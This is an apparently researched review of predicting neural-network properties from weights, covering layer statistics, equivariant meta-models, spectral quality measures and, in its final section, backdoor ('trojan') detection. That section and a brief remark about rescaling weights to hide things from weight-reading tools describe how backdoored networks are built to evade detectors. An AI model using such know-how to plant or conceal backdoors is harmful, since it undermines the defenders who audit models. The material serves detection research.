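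Averaging the token vectors accounts for some of the loss. When the linear predictor gets all the token vectors instead of their average, SANE ties or beats the statistics on five of the six MNIST and SVHN tasks. Its score for predicting CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 0.885 to 0.947, though the statistics still score higher on all three CIFAR-10 tasks. Keeping all the token vectors doesn't compress the smallest networks. An MNIST network has only about 2,500 weights, but its roughly 50 tokens of 128 numbers each add up to about 6,400 numbers.

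The two methods perform almost equally well on ResNet-18 networks. On the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the statistics predict accuracy with an R² of 0.802, compared with 0.795 for SANE. SANE predicts the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 slightly better, with an R² of 0.512 compared with 0.490 for the statistics.

### Why the 2021 encoder did better

These results seem to contradict the 2021 paper, in which the encoder beat the statistics on all ten properties tested in each of the four collections of the Small CNN Zoo. The encoder's R² for accuracy was 0.949 on MNIST, 0.962 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.927 on CIFAR-10 and 0.911 on SVHN, while the statistics scored between 0.785 and 0.829.

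One likely reason is that the hyperparameters vary in the Small CNN Zoo, while probably only the random seed varies in SANE's small zoos. The statistics predict the epoch with an R² above 0.92 in all four of SANE's zoos, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 in the Small CNN Zoo, which suggests that SANE's networks all developed in much the same way during training. Schürholt and colleagues noted in 2021 that changing only the seed produces such networks, and that statistics do best on them. In their seed-only MNIST zoo, the encoder and the statistics scored within 0.005 of each other on accuracy, epoch and gap.

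The choice of predictor may also have favoured the encoder. Both papers use a linear predictor for each input. This restricts the statistics, which were not designed for a weighted sum, more than it restricts the output of a transformer with up to 65 million parameters. In the 2020 study, boosted trees using the statistics scored higher than the encoder on all four collections. These results are not directly comparable, because the encoder's test also included snapshots from earlier in training. But much of the encoder's lead could come from its flexibility rather than from information that the statistics lack. Fitting boosted trees to both inputs would help to test this.

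The encoder's advantage also shrinks when a predictor is tested on networks trained on another dataset. Schürholt and colleagues ranked networks by generalisation gap and scored the rankings with Kendall's τ. The encoder scored higher than the statistics on all four collections when training and test networks came from the same one. Across collections, the encoder scored higher in seven of twelve comparisons and the statistics in five, and neither had a τ above 0.39.

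### Why raw weights can score far below zero

An R² of −18.8 means that the predictor's mean squared error is almost 20 times that of always guessing the mean. The SANE paper doesn't explain these scores, but overfitting is the likely cause. A linear predictor on raw weights has one coefficient per weight, or about 12,000 for the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 networks and about 2,500 for the others. With that many coefficients, it can fit its training networks closely by using chance differences between them.

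An example with a single weight shows how bad the result can be. Suppose the weight happens to be 0.50 in a training network with 40% accuracy and 0.51 in one with 60%. The line through both points rises by 20 percentage points for every 0.01. For two test networks with weights of 0.53 and 0.48, it predicts accuracies of 100% and 0%. If their actual accuracies are 45% and 55%, both predictions are wrong by 55 points, while a constant guess of 50% would be wrong by 5. The R² is 1 − 55²/5², or −120.

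Raw weights are especially prone to overfitting because the same position in the list can belong to unrelated hidden units in different networks. A penalty on large coefficients reduces the problem if its strength is well chosen. Predictions from the CIFAR-10 weights scored −7.58 for accuracy but 0.636 for the epoch, so the weights do contain information about the networks. A predictor that uses layer statistics largely avoids the problem because it has far fewer inputs.

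### Networks with the symmetry built in

When someone reorders the hidden units of the input network, the values that a permutation-equivariant network computes change order in the same way and are otherwise the same. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* builds such networks from layers that replace each weight with a sum of several terms. If neighbouring layers and biases are left out, the new value for row j and column k is

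h_jk = a·(sum of all weights) + b·(sum of column k) + c·(sum of row j) + d·w_jk

The learned coefficients a, b, c and d are the same for every row and column, so their order makes no difference. The full version adds similar sums from the other layers. The encoder stacks several layers of this kind, with nonlinear functions between them, and then averages over the rows and columns.

This design can be seen as a way to learn new statistics. When a, b and c are zero, squaring each value and averaging gives the mean square of the weights, an ordinary moment. When c is nonzero, the network can also use how weights are grouped into rows. For example, the matrices [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and [[3, 1], [0, 0]] have identical moments and quantiles but different row sums. The first has row sums of 3 and 1, whose squares average 5, and the second has row sums of 4 and 0, whose squares average 8.

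Sharing coefficients also keeps the layers small. An unrestricted linear layer acting on the 4,970 weights of a network in the Small CNN Zoo would need about 25 million coefficients. The number of coefficients in an equivariant layer depends on how many layers, inputs and outputs the network has, but not on how many hidden units it has.

The paper compares how well its best learned network and StatNN rank the CNNs in the Small CNN Zoo by accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Kendall's τ was 0.934 for the learned network and 0.915 for StatNN. On SVHN, it was 0.931 and 0.843. The learned network therefore put about 3.3% of pairs of CNNs in the wrong order on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on SVHN, compared with about 4.3% and 7.9% for StatNN.

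The CIFAR-10 margin may be weak evidence about the statistics themselves. Unterthiner and colleagues had already reached a τ of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 networks with their own predictor, almost the same as the equivariant network's score, though the two studies may have held out different networks for testing. The SVHN margin is much larger and harder to explain this way.

*Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. StatNN ranked these networks by success rate with a τ of 0.884. The paper calls it a very strong baseline, but the equivariant network did significantly better.

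The built-in symmetry matters most when the task depends on what function a network computes. An implicit neural representation is a small network that stores one image by returning the colour at any given coordinates. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* reports that its networks correctly identified the digit stored in an MNIST representation 92.9% of the time. An ordinary network given the same weights reached 14.5%, or 21.0% when its training data included reordered copies of the weights. The paper did not test weight statistics on this task, so the result only shows the advantage of equivariance over an ordinary network reading raw weights.

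### Rescaled networks

Rescaling hidden units, unlike reordering them, changes most layer statistics. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) tests how much this matters by reordering the hidden units of the ReLU networks in the Small CNN Zoo and multiplying weights by random factors, without changing any network's accuracy. The factors are drawn from ranges from 1–10 up to 1–1,000,000.

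As the range grew, rankings became much worse for both StatNN and the 2023 paper's equivariant network, which accounts for reordering but not rescaling. The paper's own network, which accounts for both, kept a stable τ with at most half as many parameters as the 2023 network.

This failure therefore affects any tool that relies on the size of individual weights, not just simple statistics. It matters mainly when someone might rescale a network on purpose, for instance to hide something from a tool that reads weights.

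### Which classes a model trained on

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how training went, which layer statistics capture well. The statistics do far worse at identifying what the model learned from. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Model Jungle, a collection of image models fine-tuned from a few pretrained ones. Each model trained on a random 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. A tool has to decide for each of the 100 classes whether the model trained on it, so guessing gets half the answers right.

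StatNN received seven statistics for every array of weights in the model and used boosted trees. The learned tools read only one layer, with weight matrix W:

- ProbeX, which Horwitz and colleagues published in 2025, multiplies W by a set of learned vectors and passes the results to a small encoder. These vectors are called probes, but they are unrelated to the classifiers on activations that usually go by that name.
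- MVProbe, by Heo and colleagues (2026), also multiplies learned vectors by Wᵀ, WᵀW and WWᵀ.
- DSProbe, one of Shin and colleagues' two methods, does the same after subtracting the pretrained model's version of each matrix.
- R-DSProbe, the other, learns what to subtract, starting from the average of the fine-tuned models.

Shin and colleagues ran every method five times, and the table gives the average percentage of correct answers. ResNet is a convolutional network, and the other three are vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining. ProbeX has extra probes here to match the size of the later methods.

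| Tool | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 65.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| ProbeX | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| MVProbe | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| DSProbe | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| R-DSProbe | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

For MAE and DINO, the statistics do barely better than guessing. This is probably because all models in a group start from the same weights and train on the same number of classes, so their weights have similar overall distributions. The choice of classes mostly affects which weights move and in what direction, and the statistics discard each weight's position. The learned tools can use these positions because fine-tuned models normally keep the hidden-unit order of the model they started from.

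The comparison is slightly unfair to StatNN, which was not given the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its pretrained model. Statistics of that difference might do better. But ProbeX and MVProbe also used the raw weights, and they beat StatNN by 19 to 40 percentage points.

DSProbe's gain over MVProbe comes from subtracting the pretrained weights. When Shin and colleagues subtracted a random matrix with the same norm instead, accuracy on ResNet was 91.2%, almost the same as MVProbe's 91.1%.

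Shin and colleagues used a much simpler method to tell which pretrained model each vision transformer came from. They ran k-means, which groups points by their distance from a few centres, on the raw weights of a single layer, and it sorted all 2,988 models correctly. Distance was enough to separate the models because those with the same origin have nearby weights.

### Networks of other sizes

Most equivariant networks accept input networks of only one size. Graph meta-models avoid this limit by treating a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Each neuron starts with a vector based on its bias. In every round, the meta-model computes a message from each neighbour's vector and the connecting weight, then uses the sum of these messages to update the neuron's vector. After a few rounds, it pools the vectors to make a prediction. The same learned functions apply to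 every neuron, so in principle neither the order nor the number of neurons matters.

Earlier graph meta-models had only limited success on networks wider than those they trained on. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, trace part of the problem to the different ways a wide network can represent the same function as a narrow one. For example, a hidden unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 can be replaced by two copies, each with the same incoming weights and outgoing weight 1, without changing the network's function. A meta-model that sums over units then counts the original unit twice. Their first change is to use averages instead of sums and to multiply each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which cancels the effect of copying.

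The two copies could also have outgoing weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The second change handles uneven splits like this by using weights only in matrix multiplication, where the two contributions again add up to 2.

Ma and colleagues trained meta-models on narrow networks and tested them on wider, separately trained ones. The tasks were to classify the image stored in an implicit neural representation and to predict the accuracy of CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers. Each change improved the results on every dataset. Performance was best when the input networks were trained with μP, a rule that adjusts the initialisation and learning rates to a network's width so that training proceeds similarly at every width. On those networks, the version with both changes kept almost the same score even when they were up to 42 times as wide as the ones it was trained on.

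The main experiments compare graph meta-models only with each other and with trivial guesses, so they don't show that statistics fail at this task. Layer statistics also have the same length at any width. After the same multiplication by the number of inputs, copying neurons evenly leaves their means, variances and quantiles unchanged. Uneven splitting changes some of these statistics. In the example, the rescaled outgoing weight of 2 becomes 3 and 1, which keeps the mean at 2 but raises the variance from 0 to 1. The second change should therefore have an advantage in theory, but only a direct test could show whether it matters for ordinarily trained networks.

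### Generating and retrieving networks

Researchers want to use weight encoders to produce new networks as well as to predict properties, which is possible because an encoder comes with a decoder. SANE encodes a few example networks, samples new token vectors near theirs, decodes the samples into weights and keeps the networks that perform best. It also passes some real images through each network to set its batch normalisation. ResNet-18 networks made this way reached about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no further training, while randomly initialised ones get 10%. After ten epochs of training they reached 91.6%, compared with 76.5% for networks trained from scratch.

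Layer statistics cannot be used this way because a shuffled network has the same moments and quantiles as the original. A decoder given only those numbers could not distinguish a working network from a broken one.

However, fine-tuning one of the example networks is a simple baseline for weight generation. The SANE paper includes this comparison for new tasks, and on ResNet-18 the advantage of generated weights mostly disappears. When networks were moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, 15 epochs of training gave 72.0% accuracy starting from generated weights and 71.9% starting from the examples. When they were moved from Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-100, the examples were well ahead after one epoch, at 51.7% to about 41%, and still slightly ahead after 15.

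In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) train the weight encoder together with a second encoder that reads samples from a dataset. A contrastive loss moves a network's vector closer to the vector of its training data. Given a few examples from a new dataset, the system can look up networks trained on similar data or decode a new network for the new data. It can then improve the decoded network by adjusting its token vectors, rather than its weights, to reduce the error on the new data. Asefaw and colleagues report that this can work better than ordinary fine-tuning.

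Retrieval is a weaker reason to use encoders than generation, because layer statistics can also be used to search a model zoo for similar networks. An encoder would need to beat that search to be worth training. The Model Jungle results suggest that it could when the aim is to find networks with similar training data, since the layer statistics in those experiments contained almost no information about which classes a vision transformer had been trained on.

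## Norms and spectra as measures of pretrained model quality

Learning to predict accuracy from quantiles requires thousands of similar networks with known accuracies. People who download a published model rarely have these, and often lack its training and test data too. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) looked for a single number, computed from the weights alone, that would rank published models by quality. They compared measures of the spectrum's shape with a baseline of ordinary norms, which are also weight statistics.

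### Fitting a power law to the spectrum

Martin and colleagues' measure of shape is α, the power-law exponent for the eigenvalues λ of a layer's WᵀW. In a trained network, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and the power law covers only this upper tail:

density at λ ∝ λ^(−α), for λ_min ≤ λ ≤ λ_max

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Their software, WeightWatcher, picks the starting point λ_min that gives the closest fit, then estimates α by maximum likelihood. For a tail with no upper limit, the estimate from n eigenvalues is

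α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ / λ_min)

If λ_min is 1 and the tail contains 1, 2, 4 and 8, α is 1.96. If the tail instead contains 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, α is 2.82. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

Martin and Mahoney's theory of "heavy-tailed self-regularization", which borrows from statistical physics, predicts that better models have smaller exponents. They expect values between 2 and 4 in well-trained layers and treat values far above 6 as a sign that the power law fits poorly.

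Because α ignores the overall size of the weights, they also define a weighted version, averaged over the L layers:

weighted α = (1/L) Σ α_l · log λ_max,l

With logarithms to base 10, the two example tails score 1.77 and 1.35. Plain α favours the first and weighted α favours the second.

### Families of public models

Martin and colleagues compared weighted α with the logarithms of the Frobenius and spectral norms, also averaged over layers. Smaller values of all three should mean better models. The table gives the R² of linear fits between each metric and the published accuracies of four groups of image classifiers.

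| Family | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The spectral norm fits best for VGG and DenseNet, and weighted α fits best for the two ResNet groups. In the largest group, weighted α ordered about 95% of pairs correctly and each norm ordered 90% correctly, so the norms are a strong baseline.

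All three measures ranked the ResNet and DenseNet models perfectly, but a random ordering of four models is right one time in 24. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, the shallowest model was also the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate. The number of layers would be an even simpler baseline, but the study does not report it.

The study also covers hundreds of other models and reports that weighted α did somewhat better than the norms overall. However, its summary includes only 108 models, from architectures that had at least five models and where the measure was related to accuracy in the expected direction. Leaving out the architectures where the relationship was reversed makes a measure look more reliable than it would be on a new family. For some of the ShuffleNet, SqueezeNext and wide ResNet models, norms were unrelated to accuracy or related to it in the wrong direction.

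Norms also ranked models incorrectly when one was poorly trained. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small had more and better training data. The average log spectral norm was 1.72 for GPT and 2.54 for GPT2-small, which wrongly favours GPT. Weighted α also favoured GPT, at 7.01 to 9.62, because the norm is one of its two factors. Plain α was lower for GPT2-small, as the theory predicts for the better-trained model.

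Plain α was less useful for telling good models from better ones. Across the medium, large and xl versions of GPT2, it hardly changed (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81), while weighted α fell from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17.

Distillation, used here to compress a trained network, caused a similar problem. A ResNet20's accuracy fell from 91.45% to 91.02% after distillation. The more accurate original had larger spectral norms on average, contrary to the usual pattern, but a smaller average α. Martin and colleagues call a sharp change in the norms of only some layers "scale collapse". This shows that norms can be misleading, but an accuracy difference of less than half a percentage point is weak evidence for α.

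### Simpson's paradox in a prediction contest

A 2020 contest on predicting generalisation provided a harder test, with about 150 image classifiers in ten subgroups. Models in each subgroup had the same depth but differed in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) used these models to separate the two parts of weighted α: the log spectral norm, which measures scale, and α, which measures shape.

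The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and test accuracy, averaged over the subgroups. A negative τ means that models with smaller values of the measure tend to have higher test accuracy.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 models | SVHN models |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Weighted α | 0.11 | −0.53 |

In all ten subgroups, α fell and the spectral norm rose as accuracy increased. The spectral norm's trend was the opposite of what the public families had suggested. Both trends reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled the SVHN models of all depths. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

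An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Model | Layers | Norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.0 | 80% |
| B | 4 | 3.2 | 82% |
| C | 8 | 2.0 | 86% |
| D | 8 | 2.2 | 88% |
| E | 12 | 1.0 | 92% |
| F | 12 | 1.2 | 94% |

Suppose someone ranks these models by assuming that a smaller norm is better. Of the 15 possible pairs, the rule correctly orders all 12 that differ in depth but gets the three pairs of equal depth wrong. Anyone using it to choose between two of the 12-layer models would therefore pick the worse one, even though τ is a respectable (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Counting layers gets the same 12 pairs right and makes no prediction for the other three, so the norm is a worse measure than depth alone.

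Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted α works well on public models because its two parts correct each other. This fits the SVHN results, where the paradox disappeared. But on the CIFAR-10 models, weighted α was almost unrelated to accuracy within subgroups, probably because α fell while the norm rose, so their product changed little. The spectral norm alone was more strongly related to accuracy there than α was, but using it would require knowing in advance that larger norms were better.

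They suggest using scale to compare architectures and shape to compare training settings. *SETOL* (2025), a later account of the theory, likewise recommends average α for comparing versions of a model that differ only in regularisation settings, and says it also works well for comparing transformers.

### Large comparisons of generalisation measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) had already designed a test that guards against this problem. They tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set had 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each. They trained each network to the same low loss, then tested how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap.

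Besides an overall τ, Jiang and colleagues calculated a controlled τ, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and averages the results over all settings and all seven hyperparameters. They calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth, and otherwise random, would have an overall τ of 0.362 but a controlled τ of 0.11.

In this table, a positive τ means that larger values go with larger gaps, as theory predicts.

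| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled τ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound using the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

For every hyperparameter, the spectral bound was negatively correlated with the generalization gap, when it should have been positively correlated. Dropout may partly explain this, since more dropout usually reduced the gap but seemed to increase the norms. The negative correlation agrees with the contest, where larger spectral norms went with higher accuracy within each subgroup.

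The path norm did much better than the other norms. It multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, squares the products and adds them up. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the path norm unchanged, which may be one reason for its success. Sharpness did better still, but calculating it requires training data because it measures how much small changes to the weights increase the training loss.

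When networks differed in only one hyperparameter, that hyperparameter sometimes predicted the gap better than sharpness did. Among networks that differed only in dropout, ranking by dropout strength gave a τ of 0.969, compared with 0.148 for the sharpness measure in the table. For depth, the values were 0.909 and 0.824. Someone who knows how the networks were trained may therefore not need the sharpness measure, though the training settings of public models are often unknown.

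Controlled averages can still hide failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, scored 24 of these measures by their worst result. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as depth or the amount of training data, and repeated each comparison with different random seeds. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it ranked the two networks incorrectly every time.

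Rankings also partly reflect noise when they include comparisons in which the difference in generalisation is too small to measure reliably. After Dziugaite and colleagues removed these, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained.

Their standard is demanding because they want a theory that explains generalisation under any of the tested changes. A measure that fails in a few cases could still help someone choose between models if they know which cases those are. Norms, for example, did better than the other measures when only the learning rate changed.

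### Label noise and newer weights

Neither of these comparisons tested α, but *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) did, in two experiments on small networks trained on MNIST. In the first, the networks differed only in their random seeds and in the share of training labels replaced at random, which ranged from none to all. In the second, all labels were correct, but width, depth, learning rate and weight decay varied. The table gives the R² for predicting test accuracy, with each case left out in turn.

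| Measure | Label noise | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| α of one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of that layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

Under label noise, α did far better than the Frobenius norm, even at the norm's best layer (0.149). Loftus explains that random labels have no common pattern, so memorising them spreads weight changes over many directions and makes the tail lighter. In the second experiment, the simplest norm did slightly better than α, though neither predicted accuracy well. The contest suggests that α did poorly partly because the experiment mixed networks of different depths. The narrow range of accuracies, from 91.1% to 98.6%, also made prediction harder.

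Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) returned to the public image models in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, comparing the old weights from Martin and colleagues' study with those available in May 2026. The table gives Spearman correlations with accuracy, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. All the measures should correlate negatively with accuracy.

| Measure | Old weights | Newer weights |
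|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | −0.88 | 0.54 |
| Spectral norm | −0.89 | 0.35 |
| Weighted α | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| α | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Free energy of the last layer | 0.48 | −0.71 |

On the old weights, weighted α was no better than either norm. On the newer ones, all three had correlations with the wrong sign. Some of the change could be because the second column covers more families, but the Frobenius norm's correlation also went from −1.00 to 0.50 among the ResNets alone. Wilson and colleagues suggest that newer training methods may have over-regularised the weights.

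Their own measure, the free energy, comes from a Bayesian model of training. Apart from a constant, its simplest form is

½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

where the eigenvalues are those of WᵀW for the last layer. If they are 9 and 1, the two means are 5 and 3 and the result is 0.26. Equal eigenvalues give 0, the lowest possible value. This is another measure of shape, since multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number leaves it unchanged.

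The correlation of −0.71 for the newer weights excludes vision transformers and models that use dropout just before the last layer. The free energy had a correlation of 0.00 on the dropout models and 0.14 on the vision transformers. The spectral norm reached −0.66 on the dropout models. As in the 2020 study, the summary result leaves out model types on which the measure failed.

### Spectral measures of language models

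*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) extended this work to language, with 28 measures and 51 pretrained transformers from eight families. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, the relationship between the Frobenius norm and quality was the reverse of that in image models, so a rule taken from image classifiers would favour the worse language models.

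It is also unclear whether α describes the spectra of language models well. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared a power law with a log-normal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, for 145 layers of GPT2-Large, and the test was inconclusive for every layer. An exponent can still be a useful summary when the spectrum doesn't follow a power law, but its value then depends more on where the fit starts.

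Wilson and colleagues tested the free energy on six Pythia and six Qwen3.5 models. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.66 for Pythia, on predicting a passage's last word, and −0.77 for Qwen3.5, on a broad knowledge test. With only six models in each group, a random ranking would do at least this well about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. The models in each group also differ greatly in size, and larger ones usually score higher. The study does not include the obvious baseline, parameter count, which might well rank the models better.

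The free energy tracked the test error of two Pythia models during training much more closely, with correlations of 0.986 and 0.965. But, as in the seed-only model zoos, the stage of training alone might predict the error nearly as well. For the image models, the correlation was similarly high only when one constant was set using the epoch with the lowest test error. The correlation was poor when the constant was computed from each epoch's weights, so the measure could not replace test data for these models.

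*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) compares spectral measures with parameter count as predictors of how well foundation models, which are large pretrained models with many uses, handle data unlike their training data. Within groups of models that share an architecture and a pretraining method, the logarithm of the parameter count had an average absolute correlation of 0.686 with performance on such data. The best single spectral measure reached 0.724. Choosing a separate measure for each group raised this to 0.824, and this step accounted for most of the improvement over parameter count.

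Ignoring the sign of the correlations hides a further advantage of the spectral measures. In one group of protein models, the correlation was −0.891 for the chosen measure and 0.149 for parameter count. In another, the values were 0.817 and −0.364. Larger models tended to be more robust in only one of the groups, so a rule based on size alone would have failed in the other.

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a new model's benchmark scores by averaging those of the models with the most similar spectra, giving closer matches more weight. This avoids having to decide whether larger or smaller values indicate a better model. However, the method could work simply by identifying the model's family, so the simplest baseline is the average score of the other models in that family.

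## Finding backdoors in whole networks

Backdoored networks, which much of the literature calls "trojaned", behave normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text. In the usual detection task, a researcher has many networks labelled clean or backdoored and must build a detector that classifies a new network without any example of its trigger.

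Some detectors run the network. The main method of this kind, trigger inversion, searches for a change to the input that would set off a backdoor if there were one. Weight analysis instead compares the new network's weights with those of the labelled networks. *MLDS* (2021) gave an early sign that this could be easy. It compared normal and backdoored versions of five types of network. With 800 training examples of each version, ordinary classifiers mostly separated the two with high accuracy for four of the types.

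### A learned meta-model

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model, a neural network that predicts from another network's parameters whether it has a backdoor. Their dataset had about 4,000 clean and backdoored CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. The meta-model was more than 99% accurate when the triggers in the test networks came from the same distribution as those in the training networks. For other triggers, they report only "some success" in the abstract. This weaker result matters more in practice because a defender rarely knows what kind of trigger an attacker has used.

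A meta-model could reach 99% by analysing the network's structure or by detecting differences in the distribution of weight values. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tried to tell these two explanations apart on a different task. He retrained part of an image model 60,000 times, each time to distinguish one of 1,000 classes from the rest, and built a meta-model that identified the class 71.3% of the time. He then scrambled the neurons in some test networks without moving the weights connected to them. This destroys what a network computes but keeps each layer's distribution of weights.

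Scrambling one layer lowered the meta-model's accuracy, and scrambling more layers lowered it further, so the meta-model was not using only layer statistics, which scrambling leaves unchanged. But its accuracy after one layer was scrambled was still far above chance, so it was not responding only to what the networks compute. The same test on backdoored networks would show how much of the 99% accuracy depends on structure.

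### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a weighted sum of a network's weights could reveal a backdoor. They first tried norms, which might be larger in a backdoored network because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. On image classifiers from a government contest, the average Frobenius norm did no better than guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 64% of the networks correctly when given the norm of every tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix).

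Their main method starts from the individual weights and fits a separate classifier for each architecture:

1. **Subtract a reference model.** If the networks all started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights from theirs.
2. **Normalise.** Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. **Sort.** If the networks started from random weights, sort the values in each tensor from smallest to largest.
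4. **Select tensors.** Fit a classifier to each tensor alone and keep the 25 that work best on held-out networks.
5. **Select weights.** Score each remaining weight by how well it separates the two groups alone, and keep the best 1,000.
6. **Classify.** Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 values.

The logistic regression gives the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ c_k·x_k)))

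where x_k are the selected values, and the method learns b and the coefficients c_k.

The score in step 5 is the distance of a weight's AUROC from 0.5. Suppose a weight is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in three backdoored networks and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in three clean ones. The backdoored network has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89 and the score is 0.39. A weight that is lower in the backdoored network in eight of the nine pairs has an AUROC of 0.11 and the same score.

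Subtracting a reference model shifts all the networks by the same amount, so it cannot alone change which groups a weighted sum can separate. Subtraction helps more when combined with normalisation. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by (0.2, −0.2) in one network and by (0.4, −0.4) in another that trained longer. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both changes (1, −1). The classifier can then use the direction of the change but not its size, which might only reflect how long the network trained.

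### Why sorting helps

Sorting a tensor's weights removes differences caused only by the order of hidden units. Swapping two hidden units with incoming weights (3, 4) and (1, 0) changes the list 3, 4, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 3, 4, but both lists become 0, 1, 3, 4 when sorted. Each position in the sorted list has the same meaning in every network. For example, the last value is always the maximum and the middle value is always the median. Huster and colleagues describe a sorted tensor as a very high-resolution set of quantiles. Unterthiner and colleagues used five quantiles for each group of weights, while sorting a tensor of 2,320 weights gives 2,320 quantiles.

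A sorted tensor, like any set of quantiles, holds no information about how its weights were arranged. Huster and colleagues also tried singular values and aligning the hidden units of different networks, but neither method reliably did better than sorting.

The table shows the AUROC with and without sorting. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
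|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street images | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street images | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ViT, street images | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting makes a large difference for most of the networks that started from random weights. Networks fine-tuned from the same model tend to keep its order of hidden units, so sorting them discards useful information. But on the contest's own test networks for street images, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99. And in two contests on reinforcement learning, where networks learn to act in simulated environments, sorting did not help even though the networks started from random weights. This may be because the method can select tensors such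 as the output layer's biases, whose order the task fixes.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The networks in the first four rows come from a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* how they designed the competition's backdoors to be hard to detect. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, divided equally among the four image datasets.

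The winning team, Exness, calculated summary statistics for each layer and fitted simple regressors to them. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024), which reused the method, lists the statistics as the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. Exness had an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.634 for the organisers' learned baseline, MNTD. MNTD learns a set of inputs to feed to each network and a classifier for the resulting outputs. It never uses the weights directly, so its low score is not evidence against learned tools that do.

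The final round used 1,000 new MNIST networks whose backdoors came from an entry in a separate track on evading detectors. A team called IUB used a learned tool, a deep time-series classifier applied to the raw parameters, and scored 1.00. Exness scored 0.997 and MNTD 0.498. If Exness used its statistics again, the learned tool beat them by only 0.003, though 0.997 left little room for improvement.

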